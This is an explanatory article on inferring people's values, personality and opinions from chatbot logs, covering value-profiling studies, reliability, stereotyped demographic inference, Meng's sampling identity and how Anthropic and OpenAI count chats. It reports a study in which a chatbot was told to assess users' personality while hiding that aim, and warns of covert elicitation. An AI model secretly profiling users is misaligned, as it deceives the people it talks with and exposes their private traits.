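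The 20 logs produced 2,207 topics, but a list of scored topics doesn't show whether someone puts fairness above loyalty or comfort. To infer those priorities, the researchers had Gemini read each person's conversation history and predict how they would answer a psychological questionnaire. For each item, Gemini gave a reply in the person's voice, a score, its confidence level and evidence from the chats. The participants also filled in the questionnaire themselves.

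The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory lists 19 basic values, including achievement, tradition and care for the people close to you. The questionnaire has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes someone ("It is important to her to be wealthy"), and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

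Some people give high marks to everything, so Yun and colleagues centred the scores within each person:

centred score = average of the value's 3 items − average of all 57 items

Suppose Marta averages 5.0 on the items about justice and 4.1 on the whole questionnaire, so her centred score for justice is +0.9. Her sister also averages 5.0 on justice, but 5.2 overall, so her centred score is −0.2. Although they rated justice equally, only Marta rated it above her own average.

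Centred scores therefore describe priorities. Each person's 19 scores always add up to zero, so an error in rating one value changes the scores of the others. If a model rates one value a full point too high, the other 18 centred scores each fall by about 0.05.

### Agreement on each value

On the original six-point scale, Gemini gave the person's exact answer 30 per cent of the time and came within one point 64 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random guesses would come within one point 44 per cent of the time if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale. If most people answered 4 or higher, always guessing 5 would do much better than that.

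A statistic called weighted kappa corrects for this. It compares the actual disagreements with those we would expect from shuffling the model's answers among the participants, and it counts large disagreements more heavily. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the model did no better than the shuffled answers. The last two columns of the table below show how well the three answers for each value agreed with one another, first for the participants and then for the model.

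| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa | Consistency, people | Consistency, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 29% | 59% | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Achievement | 46% | 79% | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Not upsetting others | 30% | 57% | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Excitement and novelty | 35% | 62% | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Equality and justice | 27% | 57% | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
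| Care for loved ones | 48% | 76% | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Pleasure | 27% | 65% | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Self-direction in action | 43% | 73% | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Personal safety | 24% | 59% | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Protecting nature | 37% | 70% | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Being dependable | 38% | 79% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Power over people | 24% | 56% | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Tolerance | 32% | 76% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
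| Tradition | 19% | 54% | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Obeying rules | 14% | 57% | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Wealth | 22% | 49% | 0.11 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| A secure country | 21% | 54% | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Public image | 19% | 51% | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Self-direction in thought | 38% | 75% | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

(The percentages fit 63 answers per value, which would mean 21 people, although the paper reports 20.)

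The model did best on humility and achievement. Yun and colleagues suggest that ambition and a modest tone were easy to recognise in a group of young, driven people. The model did worst on self-direction in thought, where it came within one point of people's answers 75 per cent of the time but had a kappa of almost zero. This can happen when most people give a value similar marks. If nearly everyone says it is important to form their own opinions, a model that assumes so will come close to most people's answers without being able to distinguish between them.

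The model also tended to rate self-direction too high and tradition too low. Yun and colleagues think this bias probably came from its training data, but the conversations could also be responsible. Only 6 per cent of the topics fell under culture, and the participants were 23 on average. People of that age may not often mention their family's customs when a friend asks about their day. More conversation would help with that problem, but it wouldn't correct a bias in the model.

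Gaps in the conversation were a problem for other values too. One participant rated the importance of a secure country 5 out of 6, but the model rated it 2 because the subject had never come up. For another participant, the model matched the person's own 5 by connecting their interest in strategy games, their reading about the risks of AI and their plans for law school. A third participant rated being wealthy 5, but the model gave it a 2, citing a cheap kebab he'd had for lunch. "It feels super forced," he said.

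*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) also invites this kind of error. It prompted a model to turn ChatGPT histories into psychological portraits and to consider what people choose to talk about, including their "omissions".

### The limit that reliability sets

*Convergent validity* is how well two different measures of the same thing agree, here the questionnaire and the model's guesses. *Reliability* is how well a measure agrees with itself, either when someone repeats it or across its own items. In the standard theory, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, so if a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.72, the other 28 per cent of the variation is noise.

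Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. Noise makes each set of scores more spread out without adding anything to what they have in common. As long as the noise in one measure has nothing to do with the noise in the other, the expected result is:

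observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

The true correlation can't be more than 1, so the square root sets the limit. With reliabilities of 0.72 and 0.60, the expected correlation cannot exceed √(0.72 × 0.60), about 0.66, even if both measures capture exactly the same value. A researcher who found 0.50 would have reached about three quarters of what was possible. (In a small sample, luck can still push a result over the limit.)

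This changes how we should read the bottom of the table. For self-direction in thought, the consistency figures of 0.18 and 0.05 give a limit of about 0.09. The participants' three answers were inconsistent with one another, and so were the model's, so we can learn almost nothing from the near-zero kappa about whether a model could detect this value. For public image, the consistency figures and the limit are all 0.78, but the kappa is only 0.07. Kappa and correlation are different statistics, and 20 people are too few to estimate reliability well, but noise is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The model's answers about public image were consistent with one another but seem to have reflected something else.

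One participant told Day, "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist". From this and similar remarks, the model gave her 6 out of 6 for wanting never to be shamed. She gave herself a 3 and said she didn't really care what other people thought of her. Yun and colleagues think the model confused private feelings of shame with worry about reputation.

### Why consistent answers can be wrong

The model's answers had a median consistency of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for the participants. This doesn't show that the model measured values at least as well as the participants did, because consistent answers can still be wrong. A single remark about embarrassment can shape all three answers about public image, and they will agree with one another even if the model misinterpreted the remark. Answers will also agree when the model fills gaps with assumptions about what such a person is usually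 like.

A model's scores can be consistent across repeated runs and still be inaccurate. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which several hundred American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. When a small OpenAI model scored the interviews three times, its scores for all five personality traits agreed at 0.81 or better, with perfect agreement for conscientiousness. But across the three models tested for accuracy, no correlation with people's own answers was higher than 0.27.

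The questionnaire had only two items per trait, which lowers the limit somewhat, and newer models may well do better. But the results show that a model's ratings can be highly repeatable without being accurate. For example, a model that gave every talkative person a 5 for extraversion and every tidy writer a 5 for conscientiousness would produce nearly the same scores each time, even if many of them were wrong.

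Research on inferring personal facts from text shows where such consistency can come from. Yun and colleagues report that Robin Staab and others showed in 2024 that language models could infer personal attributes from ordinary text almost as well as humans, at a fraction of the cost. Newer studies use people's actual chatbot histories. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users identified themselves, for example by age or gender, and had an open Meta model guess each user's country, gender and age group from the rest.

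On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Most of the evidence for country and gender appeared in the first 5 per cent of a person's history. Some of the guesses were probably easy, since a user who writes in Portuguese is likely to be the Brazilian one. The same model had also picked out the messages to remove, and it may have missed some.

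Zaman and Garimella then examined the model's errors and 600 of its written explanations. They found that it relied on four stereotypes, treating technical content as a sign that a user was male, technical skill as a sign of being Western, fluent English as a sign of being American, and contemporary interests as a sign of being young. It misidentified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as being from other countries, often the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A model like this can score well on average because many people fit its stereotypes, while consistently misjudging the same kinds of people.

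Zaman and Garimella could find these errors because age and gender have known answers, but a stereotype about values is much harder to catch. The tendency to overrate self-direction may come from a similar stereotype of the typical chatbot user as independent-minded and not very traditional. One participant in the Day study noticed a similar pattern. He said that on subjects he had never discussed, the model ranked technology and mathematics highly and moved everything else down.

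*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) infers personality profiles from two public chat collections, but warns that the profiles can be inaccurate and shouldn't be used to assess any one user. It also acknowledges that the users did not provide their chats for psychological assessment.

### What the chatbot sets out to learn

How much a model can infer depends heavily on what the chatbot asked. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, tested this with 566 Americans, who each sent 15 messages to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about. Afterwards they filled in a 60-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and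 neuroticism. GPT-4 scored the same traits from the transcripts.

The researchers randomly gave the chatbot one of three instructions: to assess the user's personality while making sure "it does not feel like an assessment", to get to know the user, or only to be a helpful assistant. The average correlation with people's own answers was 0.44 for the assessing chatbot, 0.22 for the one getting to know the user and 0.12 for the assistant.

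If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.44 means that the model correctly picks the more extraverted of two randomly chosen users about 65 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.22 it is right 57 per cent of the time, and with 0.12 only 54 per cent, which is barely better than chance.

Marta's film chatbot most resembles the assistant, so a company that scored her personality after one such chat would learn very little. A year of chats may give a different result, since Peters and colleagues expect longer or repeated conversations to improve the guesses. People with a real reason to use a chatbot may also reveal more than paid participants do.

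The assessing chatbot is more worrying as a means of covert elicitation. Users found it about as natural and pleasant as the chatbot that was only getting to know them. Similarly, people in the earlier trial trusted the sympathetic chatbot that was collecting their data. A company could double the accuracy of its profiles with one hidden instruction, and users probably wouldn't enjoy the chat any less.

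But hiding the purpose may not be necessary. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tartu in Estonia first explained the study's purpose to 33 people. A chatbot then led each person through 20 short conversations. Each conversation began with a set question, such as what important thing they had to get done that week and how it went. Personality scores from the conversations had an average correlation of 0.46 with scores from a 50-item questionnaire, ranging from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion.

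This is close to what Peters and colleagues got from a chatbot that hid its aim, though the two studies used different models and questionnaires. The sample of 33 people is also very small, so the true correlation for agreeableness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64. Matšenas and colleagues call the scores for three traits "statistically equivalent" between the two methods, but they found only that the average scores did not differ significantly, which is a weaker result, especially in such a small group. Still, their study gives some support to the idea that good questions matter more than secrecy. Because the participants were answering set questions, it isn't evidence about what a model can learn from casual conversation.

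All of these studies measure personality, meaning how people tend to think, feel and behave. Values are harder to infer, because the same behavior can reflect either a personality trait or a value. A person who always helps friends move house may be agreeable, or may dislike doing it but think that loyalty requires it.

### Preferences that change with the situation

People also want different things in different situations, which makes it risky to infer a value from a few requests. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can handle this, using 756 histories of simulated users talking to an AI assistant. In one example, a researcher writing a paper with Dr Chen wants to stick to classical methods because of past disagreements, but embraces computational methods when the co-author is Dr Park. The user only hints at these preferences by complaining about the assistant's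 drafts. The model being tested reads eight earlier sessions and has to infer what the user will want in a new one.

Kim and colleagues scored the answers on precision, the share of the model's inferred requirements that the user really had, and recall, the share of the user's requirements that the model found. The best of the ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49 per cent precision and 65 per cent recall. All ten date from early 2025 or before, so current models may do considerably better.

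When the researchers gave the models only the relevant earlier sessions, most improved by roughly 20 to 30 points, so much of the difficulty was in identifying which conversations mattered. In a sample of bad answers from DeepSeek-R1, 86 per cent applied a preference from the wrong context. Half of the bad answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 relied on what was in the request or on what anyone would want in that situation, which is the same shortcut as stereotyping.

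Models also relied more on the most recent sessions. This helped when a user had changed their mind, but it would also lead a model to treat last week's mood as a lasting preference. Yun and colleagues raise a similar worry about people who chatted with Day during exams or periods of social anxiety, when a passing state could end up in their profile as a value.

CUPID uses simulated users and assumes that each preference depends on a single feature of the situation. Real people's preferences are more complicated, so the test is better at exposing a model's mistakes than at estimating how often it would misread Marta. In the example with the two co-authors, the researcher's preferences contradict each other, but a single value, such as wanting to keep the peace with colleagues, could explain both. A model that averaged the requests would conclude that the researcher has no strong views on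 methods and would miss that value.

### A convincing portrait and an accurate one

Participants in the Day study also compared two charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and the other on the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 (75 per cent) thought the chart based on their own answers represented them better, and the other five preferred the model's.

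Some of the five had good reasons. One had misread several questions. Another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale, and said that if she took the survey again she would be more opinionated, "like the AI did". So the questionnaire can also be wrong about a person, and some of the disagreement in the table must come from participants' own errors. But people still chose the questionnaire's chart over the model's by three to one in the only comparison they made before reading the model's reasons.

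After choosing, participants could read the model's explanation for each of the 57 answers, and some changed their minds. The man who had given 5 for a secure country read in the explanation that it was "not really something I think about". "Wait, this one is really true," he said. The model's only evidence was that he hadn't brought the subject up with a chatbot. The model may have been right about something he had missed, or he may have given up a value he really held because the explanation sounded like him. Thirteen of the 20 participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues stress that this is evidence of what participants perceived, not that the portraits were accurate.

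People also tend to accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone. In another part of the study, participants rated four AI-written answers to questions about wealth, community and personal matters from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). They didn't know that the model had based one answer on their chats, one on their questionnaire, one on randomly chosen values and one on the opposite of their views. The chat-based answers averaged between 4.8 and 5.0, and the questionnaire-based ones between 4.5 and 4.9. The random ones still got 3.4 to 3.7, and some participants gave them middling marks because the answers sounded nice or general.

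The chat-based answers had another advantage, because the model could copy how people wrote. One participant recognised "the exact words" she would use. The rating scale combined whether an answer sounded like the participant with whether it matched their views, so part of the high score may reflect copied habits, such as starting sentences with "Hmm", rather than knowledge of what the participant thinks about topics such as wealth.

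The Tartu study shows the same problem more simply. Participants rated the personality profiles from their chats and from their questionnaires equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5 for each trait. But the two profiles correlated at only 0.38 to 0.58, so they must often have described the same person differently. Participants accepted both, much as the survey respondents had accepted nearly every category a chatbot proposed.

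A better test would use evidence that neither the questionnaire nor the user's opinion of the portrait can influence, such as what the person does later. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes earlier research that took a step towards this by building value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. The more two users' profiles differed, the more they tended to disagree with each other. This suggests that such profiles contain some real information, at least across many people. But the profiles and the disagreements both came from Reddit, so the result may partly reflect which subjects people discussed there. Researchers could run a similar test on chatbot logs by inferring users' values from one month's conversations, predicting their choices in the next month, and checking whether those predictions are more accurate than ones based on a short questionnaire.

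Researchers are also studying which inferences people object to. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) had a model draw personal inferences from up to 100 of each participant's recent ChatGPT conversations, then asked participants to react to them. In the Day study, 70 per cent of participants said they were not uneasy about seeing their conversations analysed, but 17 of the 20 worried about companies using the technology to create value profiles. These participants had seen the evidence behind their own portraits and could object to it. Whether users of commercial chatbots should be able to do the same is partly a question of oversight, but it also affects accuracy, because users can't correct profiles they never see.

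## From chat logs to claims about a population

Suppose the company behind Marta's chatbot accepts that it will sometimes misjudge her, but hopes that such mistakes average out over millions of users. It runs a model over a year of logs, finds that 58 per cent of the chats about renting take the tenant's side, and announces that its users favour tenants. A newspaper shortens this to "people favour tenants". Random mistakes do average out in large numbers, but if the mistakes are mostly in the same direction, adding more chats only makes the wrong figure look more exact.

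### What goes into the 58 per cent

The chats come only from people who use the product. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, reports that around a tenth of the world's adults used ChatGPT by July 2025. Nearly half of the messages came from people aged 18 to 25, according to the United Nations University's summary of the study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

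The mix of users varies between chatbots. WildChat is a public collection of a million chats that the Allen Institute for AI gathered through its own chatbot. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* reports that when two Washington Post journalists sorted 458 WildChat queries, 21 per cent were creative writing or role-play. In ChatGPT's own logs, games and role-play made up 0.4 per cent. The two categories don't match exactly, but a gap this wide surely owes a lot to who used each chatbot and why.

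Most users never mention landlords. Those who do may be tenants who have just lost a deposit or landlords who have just lost a month's rent, while contented tenants have little reason to bring the subject up.

Some people also talk far more than others. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a different study also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete histories, 202,590 conversations in all. Half of the donors had 60 conversations or fewer, but the average was 162. This imbalance can distort a count of opinions. If 90 users had 50 chats each, all favouring tenants, and 10 users had 1,150 chats each, all favouring landlords, the average would be 160, close to the real figure. The log would contain 4,500 chats for tenants and 11,500 for landlords, so 72 per cent of chats would favour landlords although 90 per cent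 of users favoured tenants.

A company can avoid this by counting each person once, but the published figures on what people discuss mostly count conversations or messages. Chatterji and colleagues picked random conversations and then one message from each, so every conversation had the same weight. For a later dataset, OpenAI drew evenly from all messages, which gives a 200-message argument 200 times the weight of a single question. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* acknowledges that the reported shares differ as a result. OpenAI also detaches messages from accounts before classifying them, which protects users but prevents outsiders from recounting the data by person.

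A log also contains many opinions that the user doesn't hold. Marta might play a ruthless landlord in a murder mystery, or paste in a letter from her building's manager and ask what it means. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, writing accounted for 28.1 per cent of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, and about two-thirds of those requests were to edit, critique or translate text that the user had supplied. So nearly one message in five concerned existing text, and a classifier can't always identify the author. Anthropic's safety software had a similar problem when it wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful, according to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

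Users also react to whatever the chatbot has just written. If it remarks that the landlord in the film was greedy and Marta types "totally", the log now contains a pro-tenant opinion that the chatbot prompted. Survey respondents readily agreed with a chatbot's summaries of their answers, so such replies may be common. A leading question in a badly written survey is at least the same for everyone, whereas a chatbot's remarks vary from user to user and change for millions of people at once when the company updates the model.

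Finally, software has to label each chat, and its mistakes may not cancel out. Suppose that 2 per cent of chats call for abolishing private landlords. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 1.8 + 4.9 = 6.7 per cent of all chats, more than three times the true figure. Labelling more chats would not correct this error.

There isn't always a clear right answer to check the labels against. Chatterji and colleagues compared their classifiers with human judgements on 149 WildChat conversations. A critical blog post, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, notes that the human judges agreed only moderately with one another about topics (kappa 0.46) and hardly at all about the quality of the interaction (0.13). When the blogger ran the study's published test for work-related messages on an invented chat that was entirely about work until a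 casual last message, the model classified it as not work.

### Meng's identity

A formula from the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng describes how much damage the first of these problems can do. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018), he starts from a population in which everyone either is or isn't in the data, and asks how far the average of the recorded people lies from the average of everyone:

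error = (correlation between being recorded and holding the opinion) × √((1 − f) / f) × (standard deviation of the opinion)

Here f is the share of the population that the data include. The standard deviation measures how divided people are. For a yes-or-no opinion that a share p of people hold, it is √(p(1 − p)), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the public splits evenly.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The gap between the two averages equals the covariance of "recorded" and "holds the opinion", divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of "recorded" is √(f(1 − f)), which becomes √((1 − f) / f) when divided by f.

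Suppose a company has the opinions of one million people in a country of 100 million, where half the public sides with tenants and half with landlords. Then f is 0.01 and the square root is √99, or about 9.95. If the correlation is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.025. The company would report that 52.5 per cent of the public sides with tenants, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

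In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that 1.05 per cent of the people who favour tenants ended up in the data, compared with 0.95 per cent of those who favour landlords. Nobody at the company would notice such a small difference. But a truly random sample of 400 people has a typical error of 0.5 / √400, which is also 0.025, so the million records give an estimate no more accurate than that sample would.

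The sample of a million is more misleading than the sample of 400 because the usual formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.1 points for the million and ±5 for the 400. The company's error would be 25 times its stated margin. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

He took the figure of 0.005 from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, in which the correlation between responding and saying one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that level, answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400. If the correlation were 0.05, even data on half the population would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

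Random sampling avoids this because it keeps the correlation close to zero, typically around one divided by the square root of the population. For 100 million people that is 0.0001, a fiftieth of the correlation in the example. People who sign up for a chatbot and mention landlords aren't selected by any process that would keep the correlation that low.

The identity has two limits when applied to chat logs. First, a company can't calculate the correlation from its own data, because it has no data on unrecorded people to compare with the recorded ones. Second, the identity is exact only if the recorded opinions are correct. Counting heavy users several times, mistaking role-play for belief and misclassifying chats all add errors, which may offset the selection error or make it worse.

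### How Anthropic and OpenAI count

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures from their chat logs. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic built a system called Clio, and *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach to study values. OpenAI followed its 2025 study with a regularly updated dataset called Signals. The latest version, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers data up to September 2026.

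| Project | Sample | Left out | Privacy steps | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio (Tamkin and colleagues) | 1 million chats with Claude | Business customers and developers' traffic | Summaries omit private details; small groups dropped; a model checks the results | What people asked Claude to do |
| *Values in the Wild* (Huang and colleagues) | 700,000 Claude chats from a week in February 2025, cut to 308,210 | Paid business plans; chats with mainly factual answers | Much the same as Clio | Values that Claude displayed and users stated |
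| ChatGPT study (OpenAI) | 1.5 million conversations | Business accounts, under-18s, people not logged in | No researcher read messages; job and education results only for groups of 100 or more | Work or not, topic, type of request |
| Signals (OpenAI) | 100,000 messages a month since July 2024 | Business accounts, under-18s, deleted chats, banned users, people who opted out of training | Personal details removed; random noise added to published figures | Much the same as the 2025 study |

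In Clio, a model first reads each chat and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out anything private. Other software groups similar answers. A model then gives each group a title and a summary, and arranges the groups under broader headings. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or chats, and a model deletes any remaining summary that contains private information. A run on 100,000 chats cost about $49.

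Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. It recovered the right categories with 94 per cent accuracy, against 5 per cent for random guessing. This is a good result, but a model wrote each chat to fit a topic. Marta's chat moved from a film to her sister to a landlord, and it isn't obvious which group it belongs in. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can miss sarcasm, can't establish what a user intended, and describes only the users of one product.

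Anthropic's researchers found no private information in the final groups Clio produced from 5,000 test conversations, but they offer no mathematical guarantee that none will get through. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from summaries like these. Anthropic also uses a version of Clio to enforce its rules. That version keeps the small groups and lets authorised staff trace results to individual accounts.

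Most of Clio's published findings concern tasks, such as building web and mobile apps, the largest category at over 10 per cent of chats. *Values in the Wild* comes closer to measuring what people care about. Huang and colleagues had Claude list the values it displayed, including implied ones, but they counted users' values only when users stated them outright. In their example, a user choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion wants the event to "strengthen our family bonds". Family bonds would count as a value, but concern for poorer relatives would not, even though the user alluded to the cost.

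This rule prevents guesses such as inferring from a man's cheap kebab that he is indifferent to wealth, but it leaves few values to count. Claude found 2,483 different human values in the 308,210 chats, yet 54.9 per cent of the chats contained none. The most common was authenticity, in 3.8 per cent of chats, followed by efficiency (2.6 per cent) and clarity (2.2 per cent). These look more like what someone wants from a draft email than like the broad aims that guide a life, so the counts don't show that people care more about clarity than about their children.

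Human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8 per cent of the time. This is evidence that Claude read the text accurately, but it doesn't show whether users hold those values outside the chat. Claude also often expressed the same values as the user, and working out who was echoing whom would require a closer look at the order of messages.

In the ChatGPT study, Chatterji and colleagues measured what people use the product for, not their opinions. They classified 49 per cent of messages as asking for information or advice, 40 per cent as asking ChatGPT to produce something, and 11 per cent as expressing something without asking for either. Claims of this kind are easier to support than "users favour tenants", because researchers can count requests for recipes directly but can only infer an opinion from a remark about a landlord.

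Signals continues the count every month. Every figure is based on the same 100,000 messages, so figures for small groups of messages, such as those on one topic in one US state, are less precise, as OpenAI explains in its guide to the data. The exclusions matter more for anyone interested in values. OpenAI leaves out people who refused to let it train on their messages, and they are probably more worried about privacy than other users. A measure of concern about privacy based on this sample would therefore miss many of the most concerned people.

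### Asking Americans instead

Anthropic has also run an ordinary survey. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the answers of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, whom the polling company YouGov questioned online in November and December 2025. YouGov took separate samples from every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and set quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. Anthropic weighted the answers to match census figures and reports a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points nationally and up to 9.1 for a single state.

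The survey included people who never use AI, so it can show how far users differ from the public. When asked about 20 possible harms, 64 per cent of Americans were worried that AI would take jobs, compared with 54 per cent of people who use AI at work every day. If Anthropic had questioned only those daily users and presented the result as American opinion, the estimate would have been off by 10 points, the typical error of a random sample of 23 people. If daily users make up between 6 and 20 per cent of the public, the correlation in Meng's formula would be between −0.05 and −0.10, which is ten to twenty times the size of the one in the landlord example.

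On other subjects, users would have made a decent sample. Among the 6 per cent of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home, 74 per cent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating it, compared with 71 per cent of all Americans. So whether a group of users is representative depends on the subject. The same people can resemble the public on regulation and differ from it on jobs, and a company that has only its logs can't tell on which subjects its users differ.

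The survey has weaknesses too. YouGov, which also ran the 2016 survey that Meng analysed, draws on a panel of people who have chosen to answer surveys online. Quotas and weights can make them resemble the country in age or education, but they may still differ in other ways, such as how they feel about technology. The 0.6-point margin covers only random sampling error. Still, Anthropic's survey has two advantages that studies of chat logs usually lack: Anthropic chose whom to describe before it collected any answers, and it can compare its respondents with the census.

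### Lessons from Twitter and Reddit

Researchers have tried before to replace polls with people's spontaneous remarks. In 2010, Andranik Tumasjan and colleagues reported that each German party's share of tweets mentioning parties before the 2009 federal election came close to its share of the vote. Andreas Jungherr and colleagues replied that Tumasjan's team had counted only the parties already in parliament. The Pirate Party, which was popular with internet users, would have come first in the tweet count if it had been included, though it won only 2 per cent of the vote.

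Tracking changes over time looked more promising at first. Also in 2010, Brendan O'Connor and colleagues found that the mood of tweets containing the word "jobs" rose and fell with polls of consumer confidence. But when Frederick Conrad and colleagues later extended the comparison to more recent years, the tweets no longer tracked the polls, and Conrad's team suspected that the original match had been a coincidence.

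People still use social media to study opinion, including opinion about chatbots. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracks when subjects such as login problems and romantic relationships with AI became more or less common on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. To check that a change is stable, it draws 100 new samples from the data and checks whether the change appears in at least half of them. This guards against flukes among the people who post, but the samples still exclude people who never post.

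The difference can be large. In 2025, an article in Harvard Business Review based on online forums ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. In ChatGPT's logs, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent of messages. People are presumably more likely to write a post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed a spreadsheet. The log avoids that particular filter, since the spreadsheet is in there too. (Even so, 1.9 per cent of messages could come from a much larger share of users, if many of them confide in ChatGPT once or twice a year.)

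### What logs are good for

The best argument for using chat logs is that nobody had to write a question. In Anthropic's survey, 64 per cent of people selected job losses from a list. When the company interviewed 80,508 Claude users, only 22.3 per cent raised jobs or the economy themselves. The two groups were different, but much of the gap must come from how Anthropic asked. People may also misreport what they do with AI, which is one reason Chatterji and colleagues give for studying messages directly.

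Chat logs don't fully avoid this problem, because someone still has to choose the categories for sorting them. OpenAI's "Practical Guidance" category, for example, includes both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted donated chats into OpenAI's categories, then used software to group the same chats by similarity, without preset categories. The second method revealed religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil. A pollster asking about "AI at work" would have missed all of these. Because the donors were online gig workers, the study can't show how common these uses are in each country, but even a biased sample can show that they exist.

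Having many chats also makes it easier to study rare subjects. A subject that comes up in one chat in a thousand would barely show up in a survey of 1,000 people, but a million chats would contain about a thousand examples to read or group. Logs can also be analyzed sooner. Anthropic published its survey in June 2026, about six months after the fieldwork ended, but in the months before the 2024 US elections it used Clio to look for unexpected risks while the conversations were still happening.

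Logs from one product can measure a change in opinion correctly even when they get the level of support wrong. If a log overstates support for tenants by 2.5 points in both spring and autumn, the change between the two seasons will still be right. But the bias has to stay the same, and growth in the number of people recorded can alter it. In the example of one million people out of 100 million, suppose the number recorded doubles while the correlation remains 0.005. The square root in Meng's formula falls from 9.95 to 7, and the error falls from 2.5 points to 1.75. The log would show support for tenants falling by 0.75 points, although nobody had changed their mind.

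The mix of users changes too. Among ChatGPT users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. If women and men talk about different things, the totals will shift even if no individual changes. Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same people over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of conversations in which people express themselves grew from a few per cent to roughly a fifth or more in every country, and that it also rose within individual users' histories. The rise within individual histories makes it much more likely that people's habits changed, though a new model that encourages more personal talk could have caused the change.

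If Marta's company counted each user once, kept the same classifier and checked whether the chatbot had changed, it could report that, among people who talked about renting in both spring and autumn, more took the tenant's side in autumn. To say what the public thinks of landlords, it would have to survey a representative sample, or at least use survey answers to correct the logs.

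## Whether people's ratings of answers match what they say they want

Most of the studies so far check inferences from logs against people's own answers, but people can also be wrong about themselves. Marta may say that she wants short, factual replies from her chatbot and then give a thumbs-up to long, chatty ones. If the company trains its next model on her ratings, it gives her behaviour priority over what she would say she wants, perhaps without ever finding out what that is.

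### When a choice reveals a preference

Learning from behaviour rests on the assumption that people choose what they prefer. For this to hold, the person must have noticed the alternatives, understood them, chosen freely, and be willing to stand by the choice later. Chatbots can easily break each condition:

- Marta accepts the first film on the chatbot's list because the other two are below the edge of her phone's screen, and she never notices them.
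- She asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit, gets two answers and picks the more confident one. She doesn't understand that it describes another country's law.
- A box asks which of two replies is better and won't close until she picks one, so she taps whichever is nearer her thumb.
- She argues with the chatbot about her sister until two in the morning and regrets it at breakfast, though the log shows a long and apparently successful session.

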